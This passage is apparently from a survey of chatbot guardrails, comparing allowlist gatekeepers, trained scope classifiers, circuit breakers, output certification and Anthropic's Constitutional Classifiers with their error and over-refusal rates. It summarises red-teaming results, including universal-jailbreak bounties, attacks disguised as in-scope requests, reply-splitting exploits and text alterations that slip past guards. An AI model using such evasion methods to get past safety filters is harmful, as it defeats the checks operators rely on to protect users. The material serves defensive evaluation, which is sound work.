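A language model can judge a message's purpose more directly. In LLMZ+, the filter that Pawelek and colleagues modelled on firewalls, a guard model receives each message with fixed instructions. The model checks that it can fully interpret the message, that the message would be natural in a customer-service conversation, and that it is relevant to the business. The first check is meant to stop text in code or gibberish. The model then scores the message's risk from 0 to 10, and the filter blocks any message that reaches a threshold. A human operator gets an alert and can take over the conversation.

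The filter was tested on a simple task from a US financial company's chatbot, logging customers in and confirming their balance. The legitimate messages came from real users of similar chatbots, and the attacks from a public collection of jailbreak texts. The charts of error rates are based on 71 messages.

The smallest guard model, Llama 3.1 (8B), did best with a threshold of 6 or 7. Many of its false blocks involved social security numbers, dates or addresses, because it tended to count sensitive data towards the score despite an instruction to score only signs of an attack. The two larger models, Llama 3.3 (70B) and Llama 3.1 (405B), made no false blocks at thresholds from 1 to 5. When Pawelek and colleagues combined the 70B model with a limit on message length, both error rates fell to zero at every threshold, because every attack scored 10 and every legitimate message scored 0.

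Those zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if all 71 messages had been attacks, a filter that misses 4% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching every one. The scoring also made attacks easier to catch, because the larger models scored each message three times and only the highest score counted. This is a strict test for false blocks, since a single high score on a legitimate message counts as a mistake. But an attack that scored 10 once and 2 twice would count as caught, although a live filter that scores each message once would probably miss it.

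The bigger weakness is the choice of attacks. Most published jailbreaks target general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are often long and tell the model to take on a new role, so they look nothing like a customer's request for an account balance. Pawelek and colleagues say that a length limit alone can block the vast majority of such attacks, and they acknowledge that attacks aimed at allowlist filters are comparatively rare. Someone who knew that the filter checks for banking business could write a short request disguised as banking business, and a public collection of jailbreaks is unlikely to contain many of those.

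The Protein Data Bank's public help desk has a gatekeeper of this kind. According to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, the gatekeeper is GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The permitted topics include submitting a protein structure, understanding a validation report, data formats and the methods of structural biology. They also include greetings, which the filter might otherwise reject as off-topic. In 2025, the archive's staff received about 19,000 messages from people submitting structures, so they have good reason to automate replies to the routine ones. The help desk limits messages to 10,000 characters, which is long enough to contain a jailbreak. The paper gives no error rates for the filter.

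*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant whose strict filter could reject valid questions for containing an out-of-scope word. When it rejects a question, the assistant now searches its documents for related permitted content and, if it finds any, offers rewordings that the user can click.

### What to tell the gatekeeper

Pal and colleagues ran a much larger test for Uber, with 2,180 messages for four kinds of assistant. The figures cover both users' messages and the assistants' replies, which Uber checks in the same way. When the filter had only a general description of each assistant, it caught 57.3% of off-topic messages and let through 25.0% of everything it should have blocked. With an allowlist of permitted requests, it caught 83.3% of off-topic messages and let through 9.9% of everything it should have blocked. After Pal and colleagues studied the filter's mistakes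 and tightened the wording of the list, those figures improved to 93.5% and 4.7%. The filter blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages in all three setups.

Adding a denylist to the improved allowlist didn't help overall. The gatekeeper blocked slightly more of the inputs it should have, but false blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

The off-topic messages were harder than those in many other tests. Pal and colleagues created 288 of them by giving one assistant a legitimate request meant for another, such as asking the banking assistant to book a flight. These requests read like ordinary customer messages, so the gatekeeper had to compare them with the assistant's job.

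The test favours the allowlist in one respect, because Pal and colleagues labelled the messages using the same allowlist they gave the gatekeeper. The results therefore show how faithfully the gatekeeper applies the list, but can't reveal a legitimate need that the list leaves out. If the bank's list doesn't mention bereavement, blocking the customer whose mother has died would count as correct. Pal and colleagues also improved the wording by studying mistakes on the benchmark, though they ran a further check on held-out messages.

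Uber first runs its filter on real traffic in *shadow mode*, which records the filter's decisions without enforcing them. It then adds legitimate requests that the list failed to cover.

Uber wanted a verdict in under a tenth of a second, which ruled out models that it could reach only through another company's servers. The smallest model it tried, Qwen2.5-3B, was fast enough but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages. The model it chose, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100% of them, but it let through 15% of one set of attacks, compared with 7% for a slower alternative. The smallest model tested in LLMZ+ also blocked too many legitimate messages. In both trials, the main benefit of a larger model was that it blocked fewer legitimate messages.

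### A classifier that compares the prompt with the message

A classifier trained for the single job of spotting off-topic messages can be much smaller than a general language model. At Singapore's Government Technology Agency, known as GovTech, Chua and colleagues built one that takes the system prompt *S* and the user's message *U* and computes

F(S, U) = 1 if U is off-topic for S, and 0 otherwise.

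The classifier also gives a score between 0 and 1, so a developer can choose the threshold. Because it takes the system prompt as an input, the same classifier can serve a bank and a museum without retraining.

A new chatbot has no users, so its developers have no real messages to train a filter on. The GovTech team had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half with on-topic messages and half with off-topic ones. To make the pairs more varied, they asked for different subjects, lengths and languages and put random words into the instructions.

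They tried two designs. The *bi-encoder* turns the system prompt and the message into separate embeddings, which further layers learn to compare. The *cross-encoder* joins the two texts and processes them as one, so it can relate individual words in the message to words in the prompt from the start. The table shows results on 17,201 pairs held out from training. *Precision* is the share of blocked messages that were off-topic, and *recall* is the share of off-topic messages that the filter blocked.

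| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained for the task | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, trained for the task | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to label each message | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The cross-encoder and GPT-4o mini differ only slightly in precision, but since half the pairs were off-topic, the figures imply that the cross-encoder blocked about 1% of legitimate messages and GPT-4o mini about 5%. Even 1% can be a lot in practice, because most of a real chatbot's users stay on topic. If 200 of a bank's 10,000 daily messages were off-topic, the cross-encoder would catch 198 of them and wrongly block 98 of the other 9,800, so about a third of the blocked messages would come from legitimate customers.

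Both designs are fast. On a modest graphics processor, the bi-encoder took 0.027 seconds per pair and the cross-encoder 0.031.

The GovTech team also tested whether the classifier would stop harmful requests, which it had not been trained to recognise. They paired each harmful prompt from published test sets with a random system prompt. The bi-encoder caught 99% of the HarmBench prompts, 97% of those from TrustLLM and 86% of those from a set written for Singapore. The cross-encoder, which had done better on off-topic messages, caught 83%, 78% and 74%.

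Randomly pairing harmful requests with system prompts makes the requests easy to reject. If a request for help with a weapon is paired with the system prompt of a health policy chatbot, the classifier can reject it just for being off topic, as it would a question about cake. Harmful requests that fit the chatbot's subject, such as asking a chemistry tutor how to make a poison, are much harder to reject, but random pairing seldom produces them.

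Another test set, JailbreakBench, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones. The bi-encoder caught 82% of the harmful prompts and the cross-encoder 68%. The scoring counts blocking a harmless prompt as a mistake, even though a harmless question paired with a random chatbot is just as off-topic as a harmful one. The precision figures for this set are therefore hard to interpret.

### Real queries are harder

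In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of JPMorgan Chase also trained a small model on synthetic messages, but they tested it on real ones. The application was a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash management product. One language model wrote off-topic queries, starting from 250 real queries and a description of the permitted topics. To make these more realistic, a second model tried to tell them from real queries and explained its choices, and a third used the explanations to improve the first model's instructions.

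The test set contained 200 real queries that people had labelled, 154 in scope and 46 off-topic. Lakara and colleagues scored each filter by accuracy and by *macro F1*. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 averages it over the two classes, so a filter can't score well if it performs badly on the rarer one.

| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained on the synthetic queries | 76% | 0.66 |
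| GPT-5.2, given written instructions | 72% | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-1B, without the training | 77% | 0.44 |

The untrained Gemma got 77% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.44, the same scores as a filter that passes every query. GPT-5.2 had a barely higher macro F1 and lower accuracy. The trained model learned something, but it still got about one query in four wrong.

The test used only 46 off-topic queries from one application, so it can't show that trained classifiers generally do this badly. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, and an experienced developer might have written better ones. Still, the drop from the GovTech scores is large. One likely reason is that people who use a cash management chatbot tend to stray into neighbouring subjects, such as another of the bank's products, and seldom ask for something unrelated, such as a poem.

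The quality of the synthetic data also mattered. When Lakara and colleagues generated the queries in a single pass, without the second model's feedback, the trained filter's macro F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.45. A company that relies on synthetic data would therefore be wise to test its filter on at least a few hundred real messages before blocking anyone.

### Training the model to refuse everything else

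A developer who controls the chatbot's model can train it to refuse off-topic requests instead of adding a separate filter. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM compared several ways of doing this. They started with a set of "accept" requests, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and a set of "reject" requests, such as summarising a news article. Each set usually had 2,048 examples. They then tested the model on those kinds of task and on others that were in neither set.

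The simplest approach was a system prompt that told the model to answer only certain kinds of request. *Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model to answer the requests it should accept correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest. *Direct preference optimisation* used the same two replies but trained the model to prefer one over the other.

The remaining two methods use the model's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers and decides whether to accept the request. It is the only one of the five that works like a separate filter, although the main model has to process the message first. *Circuit breakers* change the representations themselves. For accept requests, training keeps the new representation close to the old one by minimising the squared distance between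 them:

‖old − new‖².

For reject requests, it minimises

max(0, cos(old, new)),

which pushes the new representation towards a right angle with the old one. The model then can't produce a coherent answer to that kind of request.

In one experiment, the permitted tasks were arithmetic word problems and working out the results of described functions, and the examples to be rejected were language tasks such as summarising. The table shows how often the model, Mistral-7B, refused each kind of request.

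| Method | Permitted tasks (should be 0%) | Rejected tasks used in training | Other off-topic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

The last column is the test of default deny. Fine-tuning stopped almost everything that resembled its reject examples but only about half of the other off-topic tasks. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the two sets to permit the language tasks, fine-tuning stopped 95% of the mathematical tasks it had trained on but only 28% of the rest. The model had learned something closer to a denylist of mathematics than the allowlist the developers wanted.

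More varied reject examples largely fixed this. Fine-tuning became much stronger as Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of task to the reject set, while circuit breakers worked better when the set was narrow. Variety mattered more than quantity, since most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. A bank training its chatbot this way should therefore collect a few requests each for recipes, homework help, travel plans and legal advice before it collects a thousand for code.

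Circuit breakers also resisted adversarial prompts better. They changed the model's representations throughout a prompt, while fine-tuning changed them only near the end, which may have left gaps for an attacker to exploit. But circuit breakers were difficult to tune, and small changes in the length of training could change the results greatly. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

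The models tested had only seven or eight billion parameters and are now old, so the weak results for system prompts may not apply to the best current models. The finding about variety seems more likely to last, because it concerns what a model can learn from a narrow set of examples.

Varied examples can still be too easy. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model on synthetic conversations in which the user sometimes wanders off the subject. In one, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. The full set had 1,080 conversations across nine fields. In banking conversations, a field left out of the training, the model refused 23% of such diversions before training and 99% after.

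Sreedhar and colleagues noticed that the synthetic diversions were simplistic, so they had two specialists write new ones for 20 of the banking conversations. General-purpose models did much worse on these, while the trained models did slightly worse but stayed well ahead. A bank can do something similar by asking its staff to invent off-topic questions that a customer might ask.

### Learning from permitted messages alone

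Collecting varied examples of everything a chatbot should refuse brings back the work that allowlists were meant to avoid. Some methods therefore learn only from permitted messages and reject whatever looks unusual. They come from research on *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of spotting inputs unlike those a system was built for. Older versions check how confident a classifier is in its best guess, or how far a message's embedding is from those of known examples.

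Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, look at how a language model processes the message. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that translates a layer's internal numbers into a few active *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as company takeovers. For each layer, they keep the ten strongest features. They then count, across the permitted messages, how often feature *i* in one layer comes before feature *j* in the next, which gives an estimated probability p(j | i). A new message's score is the average of

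−log p(j | i)

over its pairs of active features. A message whose features follow one another in the usual way gets a low score, and one with many unfamiliar pairs gets a high score and is a candidate for blocking.

They compared this with a *likelihood ratio*. That method measures how much more probable a message is under a copy of a general model with extra training on permitted text than under the general model itself. If the message isn't much more probable under the copy, it is probably out of scope.

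The likelihood ratio separated out-of-scope texts from permitted ones nearly perfectly when they came from a completely different source. With online discussion posts as the permitted text and IMDB film reviews as the out-of-scope text, a threshold that caught 95% of the reviews blocked less than 1% of the posts. The feature method, using the same small model (Gemma 2, 2B), blocked 62% of the posts.

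The ranking of the two methods reversed on a harder test, in which all the texts were news stories and only one section of the news was permitted. To catch 95% of the other stories, the feature method had to block 3% to 51% of the permitted ones, depending on the section, while the likelihood ratio had to block 67% to 80%. Some mistakes were reasonable. When only business news was permitted, the feature method accepted a technology story about Intel's profits, which an editor could easily have put under business.

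Both methods performed poorly on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant that covers 150 specific purposes, from banking to car repairs. The feature method blocked 83% of permitted requests with the 2B model and 48% with a larger one, while the likelihood ratio blocked 56% and 64% respectively. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse to define a scope covering so many different purposes.

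A bank's chatbot has a narrower scope than that, but a filter that blocked even 10% of the bank's customers would be hard to justify. Learning from permitted messages alone works best when off-topic messages are obviously different from permitted ones, but almost any other method would also work in those cases.

### A guarantee on replies

All these methods can fail on a message that nobody has tested. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) set out to prove a limit that holds for every possible message, including attacks that don't exist yet. Their method, VALID, lets any message reach the model and then checks the reply, so it filters output rather than input, but it enforces the same kind of scope.

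VALID needs two models. *L* is the capable model that writes the replies. *G*, the *guide model*, is a much smaller one that has learned only from text within the permitted subject. For any reply *y*, each model can compute the probability of producing exactly that text. L's probability, L(y|x), depends on the user's prompt *x*. The guide model never receives the prompt, so its probability is simply G(y). Let *N* be the length of the reply in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models work with. VALID then works as follows:

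1. L writes a reply y to the prompt x.
2. The system computes log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)], which is large when L finds the reply much more likely than the guide model does.
3. If the result is at most kN, where k is a limit set by the developer, the user gets the reply.
4. Otherwise the system discards the reply and L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system gives the reply y to the prompt x. Emde and colleagues prove that, for every x,

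M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

If a reply y fails the check in step 3, the user never receives it, so its probability is zero. If it passes, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). L has at most T attempts to generate y, which multiplies the limit by at most T.

The prompt x appears only on the left of the inequality. An attacker can word a prompt so that L becomes almost certain to write a forbidden reply, but no wording changes G(y), because the guide model never receives the prompt. Making L more certain also raises the ratio in step 2, so the reply is more likely to fail the check.

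Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1. In a paper example, the guide model gives each token of a permitted reply a probability of 0.05 and each token of an off-topic reply 0.01. L's probability is then 2 times the guide model's for each permitted token and 10 times for each off-topic one, and the base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1 and about 3.3. If the developer sets k = 2, the permitted reply passes and the off-topic one fails. For replies of ten tokens and a single attempt, the limits are:

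- permitted reply: 2²⁰ × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million
- off-topic reply: 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 100 trillion

L's own probability of writing either reply is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. The first limit is above that, so it doesn't restrict either reply. The second is about 10,000 times lower, and it holds whatever the user types.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama 3 (8B) writing the replies and a guide model about a fortieth of its size. The off-topic texts were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography. With k set to best separate the two, the check rejected 99% of off-topic replies and 1% of medical ones. When they required a stricter guarantee, limiting the chance of giving each off-topic reply in their test set to 1 in 100,000, the system rejected 15% of good medical replies.

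Another experiment combined VALID with a standard medical test, counting an answer only if it was correct and VALID would let it through. The score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% at a limit of 1 in 100,000 and 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion.

Each of these limits applies to one exact reply, but an off-topic answer can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the probabilities add up. If a million wordings each have a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the limit on the chance of getting any of them is 1 in 10,000. Nobody can list every off-topic reply, so Emde and colleagues certify the system against a sample. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot will go off-topic only once in 100,000 replies.

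Keeping the prompt from the guide model also has a drawback. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. If a user asks how often to shower, the same reply may pass, because the guide model does not see the question. They suggest training L to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the word "shower" would show that the reply is off-topic.

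VALID also doesn't stop bad advice within the permitted subject. The guide model is small and may be unable to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so advice to take a medicine could pass as easily as a warning against it. The main model also has to write a full reply before the check, so a company would still pay for answers its customers never receive.

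## How filters that recognise forbidden use are built and tested

Every company has to define its own chatbot's scope, but most define fraud, hate and weapons in much the same way, so one developer can build a filter for forbidden uses that thousands of others adopt. The oldest of these filters match words. Later ones are language models trained on examples of harm, and some now take a written policy as input with each message they classify.

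### From word lists to harm categories

A *regular expression* is a formula for a pattern of characters. Software can use one to find card numbers in a message, for example, by looking for sixteen digits in groups of four. Companies still use regular expressions. The TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator, described in Red Hat Research Quarterly, lets users define them for both messages and replies. They work well for text with a fixed form but, like simple word lists, they can't be used to judge meaning.

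Meta's Llama Guard models pioneered a different approach, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). To build such a guard, developers collect messages, label each one as safe or as an example of a listed harm, and fine-tune a language model to produce the label. The guard can then recognise a threat even when its wording isn't on a blocklist.

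Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also use fixed sets of categories. To prohibit something outside those categories, an operator needs new labelled examples, and very few real ones may exist for rare and dangerous requests.

### Turning a written policy into training data

Researchers at Anthropic had a language model write the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language that lists prohibited and permitted classes of content. (It is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which covers how Claude itself should behave.) In their example about chemical weapons, the prohibited classes include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. They turned the two lists into a classifier as follows:

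1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests writes queries for the classes on both lists.
2. The same model answers the queries, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and adding known jailbreak styles.
4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune a language model on the mixture.

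They trained two classifiers in this way. One checks the user's message. The other checks the reply as the main model writes it. After each token, it estimates whether the full reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the score passes a threshold.

The input classifier also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the subject, and is instructed to flag any conversation it can't understand at all, so this forbidden-use filter contains a small default-deny rule.

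Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody submitted a method that got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable as a product.

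The researchers then replayed a sample of the attackers' queries to measure what each part contributed. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. An improved version did better and refused about 1.74% of traffic, though the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

The second full system covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model for its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attempts from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The computing needed to run the chatbot rose by 23.7%.

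The classifiers wrongly block harmless questions about chemistry more often than average. In a sample of harmless chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered. They flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% in MMLU, an easier one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

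### Why a denylist needs a list of permitted uses

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the examples from the permitted list, keeping only the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the permitted examples improved robustness to attack by more than 40%.

Training a classifier on examples of harmless chemistry helps it catch weapons requests. Developers usually decide how many false blocks they can accept and set the blocking threshold accordingly. A classifier trained on dangerous chemistry but little harmless chemistry tends to give high scores to both, so its developers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking chemistry students, and more attacks get through.

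The permitted list for this classifier included harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. The classifier isn't supposed to catch someone planning a bank robbery, so a company that also wanted to block such requests would need a second classifier or a longer policy. Performance fell when the researchers removed any one of three groups of permitted examples: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harms outside chemistry.

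In preliminary experiments, the researchers could also reduce false blocks by finding the kinds of harmless request that the classifier refused too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining. Whoever writes a denylist therefore ends up listing some permitted uses too, but an omission matters less than it would in an allowlist. If nobody lists bereavement, a question about a dead parent's account will usually still pass because it resembles nothing on the prohibited list.

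### A cheaper successor

A reply can look harmless on its own but harmful when read with the question it answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this in the earlier design, which checked replies in isolation. They replaced its two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the user's message first and then reads the reply together with that message.

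This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They reduced the compute with a *cascade*, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags never cause a refusal by themselves.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, the kind of small classifier that Yunis and colleagues used to enforce a scope. The probe reuses numbers that the main model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing, but training it posed a problem. Each training label covers a whole exchange, and a conversation that ends in a weapons request may open with a harmless greeting. The researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time to get a smoothed score, z̄, and gave the error at each position *t* the weight

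w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(u)),

where the sum runs over all positions *u*. In an exchange with only two positions, scored −2 and 3, the first gets less than 1% of the weight. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for giving a low score to the greeting. In a harmless exchange, a single confident alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then combines both raw scores:

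z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "high-risk find" is an attack that, on more than five of eight dangerous questions, got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk finds per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
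|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier classifiers' compute, not the main model's. If those classifiers added to the main model's compute by roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final version would add less than 1%.

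Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%. But their own copy of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that fall. They measured the 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, during which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. That figure includes any dangerous requests the system was right to refuse, so the rate of false blocks is lower still.

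### Guards that read the operator's policy

A classifier trained on one policy needs retraining when the policy changes. Other guards take the policy as part of their input, so the operator can change the rule by editing a paragraph. Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, argues that operators need this because a request can be valid in one product and dangerous in another. A question about lethal doses, for example, is routine for a hospital pharmacist's assistant but alarming in a homework helper for children. Shieldstral scores a text against whatever policy the operator writes. IBM's Granite Guardian combines the two approaches. It is trained on categories such as social bias and profanity, and IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes how users can add their own by prompting it.

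An operator could instead write a list of permitted uses, as Uber did for its gatekeeper. A guard that can follow either kind of policy works as an intended-use filter or a forbidden-use filter, depending on which policy the operator writes.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested 35 openly available guards, including the team's own. The table shows some of them. The F1 scores come from Aegis-2.0, a set of English prompts that others compiled, and the error rates come from the team's own set of unaltered Russian requests.

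| Guard | Source of its categories | F1, English | Harmless flagged, Russian | Harmful missed, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Fixed | 0.76 | 2% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Fixed | 0.71 | 7% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Fixed | 0.86 | 3% | 8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | Policy at run time | 0.85 | 3% | 10% |
| SingGuard (2B) | Policy at run time | 0.84 | 1% | 12% |
| Shieldstral (3B) | Policy at run time | 0.85 | 4% | 13% |

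The guards that read a policy did far better than Llama Guard, but so did Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories. Differences in training probably matter more here than where the categories come from. The tests used general safety data, so they don't show how well any guard would apply a bank's own policy.

A model that has not been trained as a guard can perform badly when given a policy to apply. Oblakov and colleagues gave one to the small model on which they had built their own guard, and it missed 93% of the harmful requests in their Russian set, compared with 11% for the trained guard. They also changed the prompt and the scoring, so training may not account for the whole gap. Sharma and colleagues found that their trained classifiers stopped more attacks and refused fewer ordinary conversations than a larger Claude model with written instructions. Uber got good results from written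 instructions alone, but its model was about 50 times the size of the one Oblakov and colleagues used, and it was mostly screening for purpose.

### Two measurements from 2026

HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues' own guard, labels each message or reply as safe or unsafe. It has 0.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and typically took 14 milliseconds to return a verdict. On their main Russian test set, it flagged 7.0% of harmless texts and missed 11.5% of harmful ones.

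The set has 11,879 items, mostly requests. Many of the harmful prompts have a harmless partner on the same subject, such as a question about pharmacology to go with one about drugs, so a guard can't do well just by spotting the topic. The researchers also altered 795 of the requests in eight ways that change the look or style of a text but keep its meaning. The results varied a lot between the parts of the set:

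| Part of the test set | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered requests | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Altered requests | 13.9% | 12.3% |
| Replies | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| All items | 7.0% | 11.5% |

The overall figures depend heavily on how many altered requests the researchers chose to include. Altered requests make up 87% of the harmful items and 41% of the harmless ones. A bank whose customers type normally should expect results closer to those in the first row.

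The researchers had also used this set to make decisions during development, which tends to make results look better than they are. They tested the finished guard only once on a smaller set they had kept aside. The guard missed 9% of the 156 attacks in that set but flagged 56% of the 71 safe replies. Most of those replies came from role-play, which may be why it flagged so many. Across all the benchmarks in the comparison, the guard flagged 27% of harmless texts and missed 16% of harmful ones.

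*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, October 2026) compared Red Hat's guardrails with Jev, a *decision model* from TypeSafe, on safety performance, cost and speed. Decision models are a new kind of product marketed as fast, cheap classifiers, and some developers use them as judges instead of general language models. A filter runs on every message, so a small difference in cost or delay can matter as much to a company as a small difference in accuracy.

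Rob Geada, who worked on that comparison, had explained a month earlier in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) how a developer can test a guardrail. The developer tries a few messages by hand and then runs the guardrail on large, widely used collections of risky text. These collections tend to end up in training data, which makes them less reliable as tests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught all but 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, but at least 27% of that test set overlapped with its training data.

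### What moving the threshold would do

Each pair of error rates above describes a guard at one threshold. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flags a text when "unsafe" scores higher than "safe", which amounts to a threshold of 0.50. If its owner raised the threshold to 0.80, it would flag fewer than 7.0% of the harmless texts and miss more than 11.5% of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold would have the opposite effect. One guard can therefore look safer than another simply because its developers chose a lower threshold.

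A measure called AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. HiveTraceGuard-Pro scored 0.973 on the Russian set and 0.888 on the English one, so no choice of threshold would make it as good in English as in Russian. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, takes a simpler approach and reports each guard's F1 score alongside the share of unsafe content it caught and the share of safe content it allowed.

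The best threshold depends on what the two mistakes cost, as the choice of default does. If *s* is the probability that a message is harmful, and *A* and *B* are again the costs of a false pass and a false block, blocking is the cheaper choice when

s > B / (A + B).

The threshold should be 0.50 if a false block and a false pass cost the same, but 0.01 if a false block costs a bank £5 and a false pass costs £495. Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave decision models at their default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits the task.

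The formula works only if the score is an accurate probability, and it often isn't. Training sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does, so a guard may give a score of 0.30 to a kind of message that is harmful one time in a thousand. Developers can correct for this by comparing scores with how often messages in their own traffic are harmful.

Because harmful messages are rare, a guard can also catch most of them and still wrongly flag many more harmless ones. Suppose 20 of a bank's 10,000 daily messages are harmful. At HiveTraceGuard-Pro's overall error rates, the guard would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 700 others. At its error rates for unaltered requests, it would catch 19 and wrongly flag about 160. Anthropic's developers avoid such numbers by limiting false blocks first. In their first experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set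 the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which moving the threshold can't do. Refusals fell from 44% with Anthropic's prototype to 1.74% with its improved version, and fewer attacks succeeded in the replay, so a looser threshold can't be the whole explanation.

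### New attacks and attackers who adapt

Supporters of forbidden-use filters claim that a trained classifier can recognise attacks it has never seen. Anthropic's results support this, since fewer than 5% of its 5,681 held-out attempts succeeded. Sharma and colleagues also found that a classifier generally caught more attacks when they trained it on more kinds of variation. Yunis and colleagues similarly found that varied examples helped a model refuse off-topic tasks. But the held-out attempts all concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so they test whether the classifier can recognise new ways of disguising those questions but not whether it can recognise new kinds of harm.

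The results for HiveTraceGuard-Pro are less encouraging. The guard missed 31% of harmful requests disguised with an alteration absent from its training data, more than with any other alteration. An earlier version had trained on another alteration, but in a form that differed from the test's by a few characters, and it missed 67.5% of those requests. After the researchers matched the two forms and rebalanced the training data, the guard missed 12.5%. They changed several things at once, so the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement. Whenever they trained the guard to catch more altered attacks, it also tended to flag more harmless text with the same alterations.

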